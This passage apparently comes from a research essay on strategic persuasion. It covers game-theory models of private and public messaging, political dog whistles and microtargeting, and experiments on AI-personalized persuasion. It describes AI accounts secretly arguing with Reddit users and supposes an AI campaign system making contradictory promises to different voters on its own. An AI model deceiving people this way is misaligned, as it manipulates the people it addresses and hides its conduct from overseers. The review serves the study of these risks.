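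Private messages aren't always necessary, however. Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti (2019), in *Persuading Voters*, describe an election with three voters, each of whom likes the candidate in only one of three possible situations, a different one for each voter, and mildly dislikes her opponent in all of them. The candidate publicly rules out one of the two false situations. Two voters then see an even chance that the situation they favor is the real one, which is enough to win their support, so she always wins. The public speaker in the factory example fails because voters there demand much stronger odds before they support her.

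If a speaker can commit in advance to a rule for what she will say, private channels never hurt her, because she can send the same message through all of them. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022) prove in *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* that overlapping channels restrict her only when one listener sees everything another sees.

It is less clear why anyone should trust a private speaker to keep to her rule. Castiglioni and colleagues repeat the common defence that a speaker with a long future will protect her reputation, but a reputation for following a rule depends on people being able to check. A voter who sees only his own messages can't tell whether the candidate misled one of his neighbours or all of them. In the factory example, the candidate has no need to cheat because she already wins in every situation. In other cases, the assumption of commitment reintroduces some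 of the public scrutiny that private channels were supposed to remove.

### Speakers who can prove what they say

Cheap talk poorly describes a speaker who can produce documents. In *Lobbying with two audiences*, Koessler (2008) lets the speaker make statements she can certify and finds that mutual discipline then disappears.

In the tariff example, suppose the senator has the final text of the bill and can show it to anyone. If the tariff is temporary, she will gladly show the manufacturer the text, so if she doesn't, he can infer that the tariff is permanent. Likewise, the worker can infer that the tariff is temporary unless the senator shows proof that it is permanent. Both learn the truth in private, so they would learn nothing more from a public meeting.

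Certified statements also make possible what Koessler calls mutual subversion, in which the speaker reveals everything to each listener in private but not to both in public. The last row of the table above is an example, with *v*₁ = 1, *v*₂ = −3, *w*₁ = −3 and *w*₂ = 1. In private, the senator can still prove good news to one listener, and the other infers the bad news from her silence. In public, she gains 1 from one listener by offering proof but loses 3 from the other, so she prefers to be vague in both situations. Koessler finds that in such cases the speaker is always better off in public, while the listeners would gain from meeting her alone.

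A speaker who can state only checkable facts can still manipulate listeners if he can choose how much to reveal. Titova (2025), in *Targeted Advertising in Elections*, models a challenger whose policy lies on a line from −1 to 1, with the current policy at 0. Left-wing voters most prefer −0.2 and right-wing voters 0.4, and the challenger needs both groups. He knows his policy, while the voters think every position equally likely. He can state a range instead of an exact position, but the range must contain his true policy.

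The candidate can't win by advertising publicly, because any message that attracts one group repels the other. So he tells the groups different things. When his policy lies between −0.4 and 0.2, he tells the left exactly that, and they accept because most of the range is on their side. He tells the right only that it lies between −0.4 and 0.8, and they accept for the same reason. His policy has a 30 percent chance of lying between −0.4 and 0.2, so his chance of winning rises from zero to 30 percent.

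Although he has said nothing false, one group always ends up with a policy it likes less than the one it voted out. Polarisation helps him because people who are more dissatisfied with the current policy will accept a vaguer promise. If the right-wing voters' favourite policy moves from 0.4 to 0.5, his chance rises to about 34 percent. The strategy works only as long as right-wing voters don't learn what he told left-wing voters.

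Titova argues that cheap talk alone could not win such an election. This is consistent with Salcedo's result because the two models differ. Salcedo's voters all want the same thing, and his candidate treats them differently at random. Titova's challenger needs two opposed groups and gives everyone in a group the same message. Titova notes one exception, a 2015 model by Schnakenberg in which a policy has several dimensions and a speaker limited to cheap talk prefers to discuss different dimensions with different voters, much like the senator who talks about jobs to one voter and war to another.

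In Titova's model, also, only the challenger advertises. Earlier models that Titova reviews predict that when evenly matched candidates can both send verifiable messages, voters learn the facts whether the advertising is public or private. A rival would have an incentive to tell the right-wing voters what the challenger left out.

### What people do in the laboratory

All these results assume that listeners understand the speaker's interests and draw the right conclusions. Battaglini and Makarov (2010) tested this assumption in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, with 48 Princeton students playing for money. In each round, a sender saw the result of a coin toss and sent a message, heads or tails, which could be false. Each receiver then chose between two actions. Everyone played 18 rounds with one receiver, then 20 rounds in which two receivers saw the same message. The computer reshuffled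 groups and roles every round.

In the mutual discipline game, the sender wanted the same action from a given receiver whichever way the coin fell. Theory predicts that private messages will then match the coin half the time, as guesses would. In the private rounds, senders told the truth 43 percent of the time to one kind of receiver and 63 percent of the time to the other. When both receivers saw one message, senders told the truth 94 percent of the time, close to the predicted 100. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues tested the same theory in a separate experiment and also found that public messages disciplined senders, but much less than predicted.

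The receivers did worse than the senders. In private they followed the sender's message 81 and 85 percent of the time, although it was hardly more reliable than chance and they should have ignored it. They followed it only 56 and 57 percent of the time in games where the sender's interests opposed theirs whichever way the coin landed. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that a conflict is harder to notice when it arises for only one side of the coin. They found no significant learning over the private rounds, though each game came up only three times.

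With the experiment's payoffs, this credulity makes private messages more profitable for the sender than an honest public one. A sender who always names the side of the coin that suits her earns an average of 20 points from a receiver who acts on the message and 5 from one who does the opposite. An honest public message that both receivers believe earns her 30 points in total. If she approaches them separately, she can expect only 25 in total if they choose at random, but about 35 if they follow her as often as the students followed private messages. She earns more by approaching them separately when they believe her more than two thirds of the time.

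Receivers could also be too suspicious in public. In the one-sided discipline game, senders told the truth 92 percent of the time, because they had a strong interest in being honest with the first receiver. Second receivers should therefore have trusted the message, but they followed it only 17 percent of the time and otherwise did the opposite. They seem to have considered their own conflict with the sender and overlooked the first receiver. Receivers made fewer mistakes of this kind as the two-receiver rounds went on.

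In Battaglini and Makarov's experiment, no sender spoke privately to two people in the same round, so none could tell them different things. The receivers also knew how much the sender would gain from each of their choices, and most still believed private messages that they had no reason to trust. The parts manufacturer would have less information, since he may not know about the senator's donor or realise that her AI system is also talking to the mill workers.

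## Targeted political messages before conversational AI

Politicians were telling different groups different things long before they had software to help them. *Dog-whistling and democracy* (Tillyris, 2023) retells a story from the journalist Peter Oborne about Tony Blair, who was Britain's prime minister at the time. In 1999, Blair gave an interview to the left-leaning *Guardian* with a copy of *Bring Home the Revolution*, a *Guardian* columnist's book attacking the British monarchy, on display as if he were partway through it. When he was interviewed by the *Daily Mail*, most of whose readers support the monarchy, he denied any association with republicanism.

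Blair's two audiences were separate only because readers habitually bought one newspaper and not the other. Anyone could buy both, and Oborne put the two interviews side by side. A speaker who uses this method relies on few people making that comparison.

### One speech with two meanings

A coded phrase removes even that risk, because everyone hears the same speech. Journalists call such a phrase a dog whistle, after the whistle that dogs can hear and people can't. Saul (2016), in *Dogwhistles, Political Manipulation and Philosophy of Language*, adopts the linguist Kimberly Witten's definition of a deliberate dog whistle, in which the speaker chooses words with two plausible meanings, one of them a private message to part of the audience, and hides that message so well that the rest don't know it exists.

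In his 2003 State of the Union speech, for example, George W. Bush said there was "wonder-working power" in the goodness of the American people. Most listeners heard ordinary inspirational language, but evangelical Christians recognised a line from a hymn about the power of Christ and could conclude that Bush was one of them. Bush also made a point of opposing the Supreme Court's 1857 *Dred Scott* decision, which held that slaves remained slaves even in free territory. This puzzled many people, since hardly anyone defends the decision. But opponents of abortion often compare it with *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that then protected abortion rights, and they understood that he wanted *Roe* overturned.

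Dog whistles largely defeat the consistency constraint, because a reporter who compares the speaker's statements finds the same words every time. To expose the hidden message, she has to know the code and then convince other people that the speaker meant it, which he can deny.

A hidden appeal to prejudice can still lose its effect when someone points it out. An advertisement supporting George H. W. Bush for president in 1988 told the story of Willie Horton, a convict who raped a woman and stabbed a man while on temporary release from prison in Massachusetts, where Bush's opponent, Michael Dukakis, was governor. The advertisement never mentioned race, but it showed a photograph of Horton, who is black. According to Saul, the political scientist Tali Mendelberg found that racially resentful voters who saw more of the advertisement were more likely to favour Bush. The link weakened after Jesse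 Jackson, the civil rights leader, called the advertisement racist. Similarly, in Mendelberg's experiments, racial resentment influenced people's policy views after they saw an advertisement that only hinted at race, but not after they saw one that mentioned it openly.

Saul concludes that this kind of message fails once listeners recognise its purpose. Tillyris is less confident, because a politician can pretend not to understand when challenged and voters may not care enough to punish him.

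### Winning without a mandate

In 2005, the political theorists Robert Goodin and Michael Saward asked what a party may do with its victory if it won because two groups of voters understood its dog whistle in opposite ways. In their example, which Saul quotes, a conservative party sends racists a coded message that its traditional supporters would repudiate. Half of its voters choose it for the coded message and the other half for its traditionally decent policies on race.

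Goodin and Saward think that this party has a mandate to rule, since everyone who voted for it wanted it to govern, but no policy mandate on race. It can't claim that voters endorsed either of the two policies that won it their votes. The argument applies equally to messages sent separately. If the senator wins by promising the parts manufacturer a temporary tariff and the mill workers a permanent one, she can't say that the voters chose either.

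Saul thinks that Goodin and Saward judge the party too leniently. Many people vote on a single issue. Someone who supports a party only because she expects it to ban abortion has hardly agreed to let it govern regardless of what it does about abortion. If the party misled enough people like her, its mandate to rule is in doubt too.

Tillyris objects that candid parties don't have policy mandates either. He draws on *Democracy for Realists* (2016), in which Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue that people vote mainly out of group loyalty, so even a landslide is weak evidence of which policies they want. Goodin himself has conceded that an ordinary manifesto is a mix of proposals, none of which need have majority support. Tillyris adds that politicians have to hold together groups that dislike each other, and could rarely do so if they were frank with all of them.

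He is probably right that most winners have weaker mandates than they claim. But voters can read a published manifesto before they vote and quote it afterwards, including the parts they dislike. If a party promises opposite things to different voters, they have no shared promise to hold it to.

Goodin and Saward warn parties that they undercut their own authority when they use dog whistles. But lacking a mandate matters little to a strategic arguer. The senator wants a tariff, and her lack of authority will bother her only if somebody exposes it.

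### Letters and advertisements

A politician can be more explicit in a letter than in a coded phrase. From the 1970s, better polling and population data let campaigns mail different letters to different kinds of voters. *The Persuadable Voter* (2008), by the American political scientists Sunshine Hillygus and Todd Shields, explains why this was so useful. Many voters disagree with their own party on some issue. Some Democrats, for example, oppose abortion. A Republican candidate can win some of them by raising abortion as a *wedge issue*, one that splits the other side's supporters. On television, the same appeal would put off people who support abortion rights, so the candidate does better to raise it only with people he expects to agree. He can do this while holding the same position on abortion throughout the campaign.

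The internet made it easier to choose who receives a political message. In April 2005, an *Observer* article quoted by World Wide Words, a website about the English language, described Michael Howard, then leader of Britain's Conservatives, as targeting opponents of abortion and people hostile to immigrants with messages that might have repelled most voters if he had broadcast them. The article called this dog-whistle campaigning, although a message doesn't need to be coded if it reaches only the chosen group.

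Social media companies then began selling advertisements that only chosen users would see. In 2018, the public learned how far such targeting could go when the *Observer* journalist Carole Cadwalladr reported on Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The company used data from about 200,000 Facebook users who had taken a personality test to build profiles of up to 87 million people, who had not given informed consent. It scored them on five traits, such as neuroticism and openness, and helped political clients choose messages to match those traits. A British parliamentary committee worried that such a campaign might frighten a nervous person into believing they needed a gun. These facts don't establish whether the profiles made the messages more persuasive. *The platform economy's infrastructural transformation of the public sphere* describes the company's methods as fairly standard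 for digital campaigns.

In *Pseudo-public political speech*, Heawood (2018) calls targeted political advertising "pseudo-public" because it looks like a billboard but reaches people privately, like a letter. People know whether they are reading a public billboard or a private letter, but those who mistake a targeted advertisement for a billboard may believe private cheap talk that they ought to ignore.

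Heawood lists six complaints about microtargeting. Three concern the misuse of personal data, misinformation and foreign interference, and another is that an advertisement might not reveal that it is political. The other two bear directly on the publicity constraint. Rivals can't correct a claim they never see, and a party can make conflicting promises. It might tell some voters that it will stop net immigration from rising and tell others that foreign workers will fill shortages of skilled labour. Like Goodin and Saward, Heawood thinks such a party might win without a clear mandate.

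He then argues that publicity wouldn't solve much. In the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, a Leave campaign bus carried the claim that Britain sent the EU £350 million a week. Critics challenged the figure in public, but he thinks this didn't make the claim less effective. Newspapers also publish distorted stories and advertising that looks like journalism. He concludes that public and private political messages differ only in degree.

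The bus is good evidence that public scrutiny can fail to stop a false claim. But everyone who saw it read the same claim, so it doesn't show that a campaign could have put two opposite promises about immigration on the same bus.

### Contradiction and selective emphasis

A German case closely resembles Heawood's example. Before the federal election of September 2021, the Free Democrats (FDP), a pro-business liberal party, committed to "more climate protection" in a Facebook advertisement aimed at people with "green" interests. In another, aimed at frequent travellers, the party rejected "government measures, restrictions on freedom or bans" as an answer to challenges such as climate change. Lomas (2023), in *Facebook political microtargeting at center of GDPR complaints in Germany*, writes that the two advertisements directly contradicted each other.

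The pair came to light through *ZDF Magazin Royale*, a late-night show on German public television. In April 2021, the show asked its viewers to install Who Targets Me, a browser extension that logged the political advertisements they saw and how the sender had targeted them. PPC Land's *microtargeting practices raise privacy concerns ahead of snap election* reports 134,000 advertisements shown to 17,451 users. The sample size is uncertain, however, because noyb (2021), a privacy group that worked with the programme, gave a figure of only 4,000 people with the extension.

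Facebook already had a public library of political advertisements, but the programme found that thousands were missing from it. According to noyb, Facebook also kept secret how parties targeted voters. Without that information, someone could have found both FDP messages in the library without knowing that the party was showing them to different people.

The contradiction is less clear than Lomas suggests, because a party can consistently want more climate protection and fewer bans, and the FDP had defended both in public. At its party conference in May 2021, its general secretary, Volker Wissing, said that competition, not the state, should decide what did most for the climate. Another leading member, Marco Buschmann, wanted a national cap on carbon emissions, with permits that companies could trade.

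Still, a national cap on emissions is a government measure, so the advertisement for travellers, taken literally, ruled out the party's own climate policy. A green voter who saw only the first advertisement, like the parts manufacturer who hears only about jobs, had no reason to ask how the party would protect the climate without bans.

The legal consequences stemmed mostly from how parties chose who saw their advertisements, rather than from what the advertisements said. In March 2023, noyb complained to regulators that six other German parties had used people's political opinions to target advertisements. The Berlin data protection authority then opened its own investigation of the FDP. In October 2026, according to noyb's *C061-06 Partei DIE LINKE*, the authority reprimanded one of the six, the Left party.

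To find out whether the FDP's pair was typical, one would have to compare advertisements across whole campaigns. Researchers at the University of Mainz (2021) counted the advertisements that the main parties and their lead candidates placed on Facebook and Instagram from 30 August 2021. The FDP ran 184 different advertisements in 1,433 versions, out of a total for all parties of 429 advertisements in 1,983 versions. The FDP therefore averaged almost eight versions per advertisement, while the other parties averaged just over two. The researchers took this as a sign that the FDP was sending many messages to many target groups, though a count of versions can't show whether any of them conflicted.

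*A Consistent Picture* (Haßler, Wurst and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,029 ordinary Facebook posts from the last four weeks of the same campaign with 1,197 posts that parties had paid to spread further and 2,643 advertisements. Ordinary posts go mainly to a party's followers, while paid ones can reach anyone the party chooses. Coders noted which of eight policy areas each item mentioned. In their ordinary posts, the parties concentrated on subjects that voters already associated with them, such as the environment for the Greens. In the material they paid for, most parties stressed social policy, such as pensions and rents, including some parties that weren't known for it.

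That is selective emphasis. The method couldn't have revealed anything worse, such as contradictory positions, because the coders recorded each advertisement's topic but not which side it took. They would have coded both of the FDP's climate messages as "environment".

Other studies suggest that parties were fairly cautious. A study of the 2021 campaign published by Medienanstalt NRW, a German media regulator, found that advertisements shown only to women or only to the young were a modest share of the total. Stuckelberger and Koedam (2022) found that parties' advertisements tend to reach people who already lean their way, with women more likely to see those of left-wing parties and younger people those of green parties. A party gains little by telling its own supporters something that contradicts what it tells everybody else. Haßler and colleagues also cite research from the United States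 and Canada in which parties mostly used advertisements to repeat their core messages.

On this evidence, selective emphasis was common and outright contradiction was rare. The evidence on contradiction is weaker, however, because contradictions are much harder to count than the subjects of advertisements. Finding them requires comparing advertisements in pairs and knowing the party's policy well enough to tell a conflict from a difference in tone. None of these studies did that for a whole campaign.

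### What held campaigns back

Campaigns also had practical reasons to vary only what their messages emphasized, including the work of writing each version. Eight versions of an advertisement, roughly the FDP's average, are enough to cover every combination of three yes-or-no traits, such as being a woman, being over 40 and living in a city. Ten traits would take 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions of each advertisement, so a party with 184 advertisements would need about 188,000 versions.

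AI removes most of this cost. *How Far Did They Go* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyses comments from an experiment in which University of Zurich researchers secretly used AI accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum for debating opinions. The accounts posted more than 1,500 comments between November 2024 and March 2025. For each one, the system wrote sixteen candidate replies and had a language model choose the best. Paying people to write sixteen drafts of every letter would be too expensive for a campaign.

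Poor data also limited campaigns. In 2019, German parties described rather crude targeting methods to the European Data Journalism Network for *How parties court voters online*. The Christian Democrats said they targeted only by postcode. The FDP used gender, region and whether people had interacted with its Facebook content, and the Greens added interests and behaviour.

Crude targeting is a bigger problem for a campaign that contradicts itself than for one that varies its emphasis. The same postcode may contain both mill workers and the owner of a factory that buys steel. If the senator sends the owner a letter about jobs that she meant for the workers, she loses only the postage. But she may lose his vote if the letter promises a permanent tariff, and he may show it to someone who received the other promise.

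AI reduces this limit but doesn't remove it. The Zurich researchers used language models to infer people's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from what they had posted on Reddit. Such guesses can be wrong, but a system that holds a conversation can also ask the manufacturer what he does for a living. Campaigns can often work around missing data anyway. Just before the German election of February 2025, noyb reported that some parties had stopped selecting people by their political views and were instead using proxies, such as whether they liked bands popular on the right.

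Finally, people who work on a campaign can reveal what it is doing. Christopher Wylie, who had worked at Cambridge Analytica, helped bring the story about the company to light. A campaign that mails contradictory promises has to tell its writers the plan, and any of them might tell a reporter.

An AI system can replace the writers, but somebody still has to set it up. The Zurich accounts argued on an open forum for four months, and the moderators announced the experiment only after the researchers had contacted them. If the senator wants her system to promise the manufacturer one thing and the mill workers another, she or an aide has to tell it to, unless she tells it only to win votes and it starts making conflicting promises by itself. Fewer people would know about the plan than in a mail campaign, but the instructions would exist in writing, and an aide who fell out with her could leave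 with a copy.

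## What tailoring to the individual adds to persuasion

An AI system can write a thousand versions of an advertisement almost as cheaply as one, but a campaign has a reason to use them only if they persuade people better than a single good version would. Premise 4 of the escape argument, that a speaker gains by telling different people different things, depends partly on whether they do. Experimental results range from a clear gain to none. The results conflict less than they seem to, because researchers compared tailored messages with alternatives that varied widely between experiments.

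### Four ways to tailor

Suppose the senator uses an AI system to argue for her steel tariff with a retired nurse. Her staff can give the system a demographic profile of the nurse, such as her age, education and party, and tell it to use the profile. To learn whether the profile helps, an experimenter should run the same model with and without it, keeping the issue, the side and all other instructions the same. If the experimenter instead compares the model with a human writer, any difference in persuasion may come from the writer rather than the profile.

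The staff can also tailor the message to the nurse's personality or values, perhaps by stressing loyalty if she values it more than fairness. To test this kind of tailoring, experimenters have to separate the effect of the message from the effect of the person's traits. People who are open to new experiences, for example, may like any advertisement for a new gadget. A fair test therefore shows some of them an advertisement written for open people and others a generic one.

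The staff might learn more from the nurse's past chats. In Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* (2026), marketing researcher Jake Teeny says that people often write to chatbots as they would to a confidant, and that a chatbot could prompt them to reveal things that help target them. A fair test would give one copy of the system the nurse's chat history and another a stranger's. As a rough substitute for chat history, some experimenters have used a paragraph in which participants explain their views.

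Lastly, the system can respond to what the nurse says. If she says she worries about the price of cars, it can address that without any prior data about her. To measure what this adds, an experimenter would compare a conversation with a fixed text that contains the same facts and takes as long to read. This kind of tailoring is hard to remove, because a chatbot without a profile of the nurse still responds to whatever she types. So in studies of conversations, even the "generic" version tailors to some degree.

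### Why the gain depends on differences between people

Tailoring can help only if different people respond best to different messages. Suppose the senator has one argument about jobs and another about war, and is addressing two equally large groups of voters. The invented numbers below show how far each argument moves each group toward her side, in points on a 100-point scale.

| | Mill towns | Suburbs | Average |
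|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, jobs | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Case 1, war | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Case 2, jobs | 8 | 7 | 7.5 |
| Case 2, war | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |

In case 1, the senator moves people by 6 points on average if she gives everyone the same argument, and by 8 if she matches the argument to each group. In case 2, the argument about jobs works better on both groups. She would send it to everybody even if she knew everything about them, so tailoring adds nothing.

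More generally, let *e*(*m*, *i*) be the distance that message *m* moves person *i*. The most that tailoring can add is

*G* = average over *i* of [max over *m* of *e*(*m*, *i*)] − max over *m* of [average over *i* of *e*(*m*, *i*)].

The first term is the average result when each person gets the message that works best on them, and the second is the average result when everyone gets the best single message. A speaker who has to guess which message works best on each person gains less than *G* from tailoring, and can even do worse than with the best single message.

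The formula also shows how a weak comparison can make tailoring look good. In case 2, a speaker who chose between the two arguments by tossing a coin would average 6.5 points. Compared with that, a speaker who "tailors" seems to gain a full point, even though she sends everyone the same argument about jobs.

In 2023, Ben Tappin and colleagues tested ready-made messages on a sample of people and used machine learning to select those that worked best on particular demographic groups (described in Argyle, Busby and colleagues, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, 2025). The matching helped, but mainly on one of the two policy issues they studied. This method measures which messages work on which groups, whereas a language model that receives a profile has to predict what will work.

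### What the 81.2 percent figure compares

A widely quoted figure comes from an experiment in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 900 people in the United States debate questions in writing for about ten minutes, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. They randomly assigned each participant a side and an opponent, which was either another participant or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. They also randomized whether the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

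Salvi and colleagues found that participants who debated GPT-4 with access to their profile had 81.2 percent higher odds of ending in greater agreement with their opponent than participants who debated a human without that access. Odds are the chance that an outcome happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30 percent of the people who debated humans reached a given level of agreement, about 44 percent of those who debated the personalized GPT-4 would reach it. When the two kinds of opponent were not equally persuasive, the personalized GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4 percent of the time, which is 1.812 divided by 2.812.

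In that comparison, GPT-4 had a profile and the human opponents did not, so the difference can't be attributed to the profile alone. GPT-4 without a profile had 21.9 percent higher odds than the humans, a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so adding the profile was associated with about 49 percent higher odds. This is the relevant estimate for tailoring, but it is much less certain than the 81.2 percent figure.

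The article originally reported a *P* value of 0.04 for this comparison, just under the usual threshold of 0.05 for ruling out chance. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published an *Author Correction* to fix a calculation error. The correct value is 0.07, and the plausible range runs from odds 2.9 percent lower with a profile to odds 127.6 percent higher, so the result is compatible with a large benefit from the profile or none. They now write that this comparison alone can't establish that personalization adds anything to GPT-4.

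Some later papers get the baseline wrong. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), which appeared a month after the correction, gives 81.2 percent as the advantage over a persuader without personal data and cites it as evidence of a consensus that personalization is decisive. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) lists the experiment among those in which personalized content beat generic content. Their mistake is more understandable because they cite the 2024 working paper, which contained the original *P* value.

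Participants' opinions hardly moved in that working paper, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024). On average, those who debated humans ended 0.22 points further from their opponent on the five-point scale, and those who debated the personalized GPT-4 ended 0.14 points closer. Most of the gap therefore came from people moving away from their human opponents. Salvi and colleagues suspect that participants partly persuaded themselves by writing out their own arguments before reading the other side's.

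A study of advertising has a different problem with its baseline. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write one-line advertisements for an invented phone, one for people high in openness and another for people high in neuroticism, a tendency to worry. They tested these and lines by human writers on 400 people. Among those who saw the AI's line for open people, very open people rated the phone 4.14 out of 5 and less open people rated it 3.71. The two groups' intentions to buy differed by about as much. The AI's line for neurotic people did no better with its intended audience, who rated the phone 3.84, compared with 4.00 among everyone else, a difference that could be chance.

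This design compares two kinds of people who read the same line, and no one saw a generic line. Open people may just be more interested in new phones, so the result for openness is weak evidence that the tailoring worked. The result for neuroticism gives no sign that it did.

The same researchers then tested advertisements that weren't tailored to personality. They asked 800 people to choose between an AI-made and a human-made advertisement, each built on a general principle such as expert endorsement or popularity. People preferred the AI's version 59.1 percent of the time, whereas the AI's earlier personality-based lines had roughly tied with the human ones. This shows that a model can outdo human writers without knowing anything about the reader. It doesn't show that general appeals beat personal ones, because the later advertisements also came from newer models and included pictures.

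### Tailored messages against good generic ones

The clearest gains come from studies that matched messages to psychological traits. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports four studies, with 1,788 participants in all, in which ChatGPT's personalized messages had more influence than messages that were not personalized. The model needed only one short prompt that named or described the trait. The advantage appeared for consumer products and for political appeals on climate. The studies tested personality traits, political ideology and moral foundations (the kinds of moral concern that weigh most with a person).

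In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), a second team used ChatGPT to reword political advertisements for readers with different personalities and found the tailored versions slightly more persuasive. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies in which such advertisements remained more persuasive than untargeted ones even when a pop-up warned readers about the targeting.

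How much a campaign gains from tailoring depends on how good its generic message already is. Knowing something about the reader gives a writer concrete material, while a careless request for a general message may produce something bland. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) tested tailoring against a stronger generic message. GPT-4 wrote political messages for some participants using their true demographic and political attributes, for others using false ones, and for a third group using none, which was the "best message" condition. All three kinds of message were persuasive compared with a control group, but those based on true attributes had no advantage over the best message.

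Argyle and colleagues got the same result in two experiments from May 2024, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on how much teachers should bring their own politics into the classroom. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's existing view. Some participants read a generic message, and others read one that GPT-4 had tailored to their traits and beliefs. The rest had a six-turn conversation with GPT-4, either a direct argument or a "motivational interview", in which it drew out their own reasons for changing their minds. Attitudes generally moved by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation did clearly better than the generic message.

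Argyle and colleagues also found that GPT-4's full texts differed recognisably between the generic and tailored conditions. But when another model summarised each text's main argument in one sentence, the summaries from all the conditions overlapped strongly. GPT-4 had apparently used the profiles to present much the same argument differently. The experiment therefore provides much more evidence about tailored presentation than about tailored reasons.

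A much larger study, published in *Science* in 2025, did find a gain, but a small one. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had AI systems argue with British adults for a fixed position on a political issue. They measured the percentage-point shift, meaning the average movement on a 0 to 100 agreement scale compared with a control group. They gave the systems personal information in three ways:

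- They added the participant's starting opinion, and a written explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained the model further on conversations that came with this material and nine facts about each person, such as age and party.
- They trained a second model to use the same information to pick the most persuasive of several draft replies.

On average, personalization added 0.43 points to a shift of 8.5, or about 5 percent, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than a point in any experiment. These gains are consistent with Argyle and colleagues' result, because their experiments could not reliably detect differences below about 1.5 points.

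A campaign could gain more by improving the message it sends to everyone than by tailoring it to individuals. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to concentrate on facts and evidence, it moved people 2.29 points further than when they told it only to be as persuasive as possible. This gain was more than five times the gain from personalization and required no personal data.

They take the small gain as evidence that people respond to political arguments in broadly similar ways, which would make *G* small. But the gain could also be small because the models' predictions were poor, even if *G* is large. Pretesting like that of Tappin and colleagues (2023) could help distinguish these explanations, since it measures which message works on which group.

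Summaries can make this research sound more settled than it is. Kellogg Insight says existing studies commonly find that individualized messages do better than generic ones, which fits the results of Matz and colleagues but not those of Argyle and colleagues. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that only one of the studies it reviewed had explicitly used personalization. Most of the models in these experiments are now old. Newer ones may be better at tailoring, but they probably write better generic messages too, so the difference in persuasiveness could grow or shrink.

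### Better data and wrong data

Tailoring might work better with information more specific to the issue than age and party. Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, tested this with 813 people in China, who discussed genetically modified food with a chatbot based on the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. The chatbot received a participant's demographics, their beliefs about the risks of such food, both, or neither. Across all four groups, attitudes toward the food improved from 3.77 to 4.62 on a seven-point scale.

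Neither demographics nor risk beliefs made a reliable difference alone. Together they added 0.19 points (*P* = 0.031). This evidence is fragile because the researchers made three comparisons with the control group, and a strict correction for that would lower the significance threshold to about 0.017. When they split the sample, the gain was significant only among participants who already saw little risk in the food, and not among those a persuader would most need to win over.

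Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, recruited 1,802 Republicans who believed some claim of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Each participant described one such claim and then discussed it with an AI system. One version of the system tailored its case by supplying relevant information, and the other appealed to the participant's values. Both versions lowered people's confidence in the claim, and their effects did not differ significantly.

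But both versions answered the person's own claim, so the experiment compares two kinds of tailoring. The only untailored rebuttal was just a statement that the claim was wrong, which differs from a conversation in much more than tailoring.

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) used the most intrusive data so far, participants' heart rate and pupil size. Twenty-four people wore virtual-reality headsets with built-in sensors while a chatbot argued against opinions they held. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received these measurements, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone. The researchers told participants about this only halfway through the study. Before then, participants rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the measurements and 2.33 when it didn't. Over the whole study, they moved toward its position in 25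 of 47 conversations with the measurements and 12 of 46 without. Their opinions shifted 0.57 points further on a seven-point scale when the chatbot had the measurements.

That would be a much bigger gain than personal information produced in the *Science* study, but with so few people the plausible range runs from 0.06 to 1.07 points. In conversations without signals, Wei and colleagues also removed the instructions to infer the person's state and adapt to it, so the signals alone may not explain the gain. The chatbot asked fewer questions when it had the signals, and people might find a more assertive opponent more persuasive even if it had no data on their pulse. In a pilot test, judges rarely saw any emotional adaptation when the chatbot had only the instructions, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. A better control would keep the instructions and give the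 chatbot another person's heartbeat data.

Tailoring a message with wrong data about the reader can do harm. Caffier and colleagues showed people six social media posts from cancer charities and let them divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. Humans and GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, wrote the posts. Some were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, and the rest were tailored to someone with the opposite profile. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might read an appeal meant for a young, secular, left-leaning woman.

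In a first study with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones. In a second, with 642, a tailored post received 13.7 percent of the bonus on average and a generic one 11.1 percent, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. These averages combine human and AI posts. The AI posts were the same as in the first study, but the human posts came from new writers, whom the researchers had asked to write for someone like themselves. Participants rated the AI's generic and tailored posts about equally persuasive, at 4.94 and 4.93 out of 7. So the gain in donations might come more from the human writers, although the statistical test did not detect a difference between the two sources.

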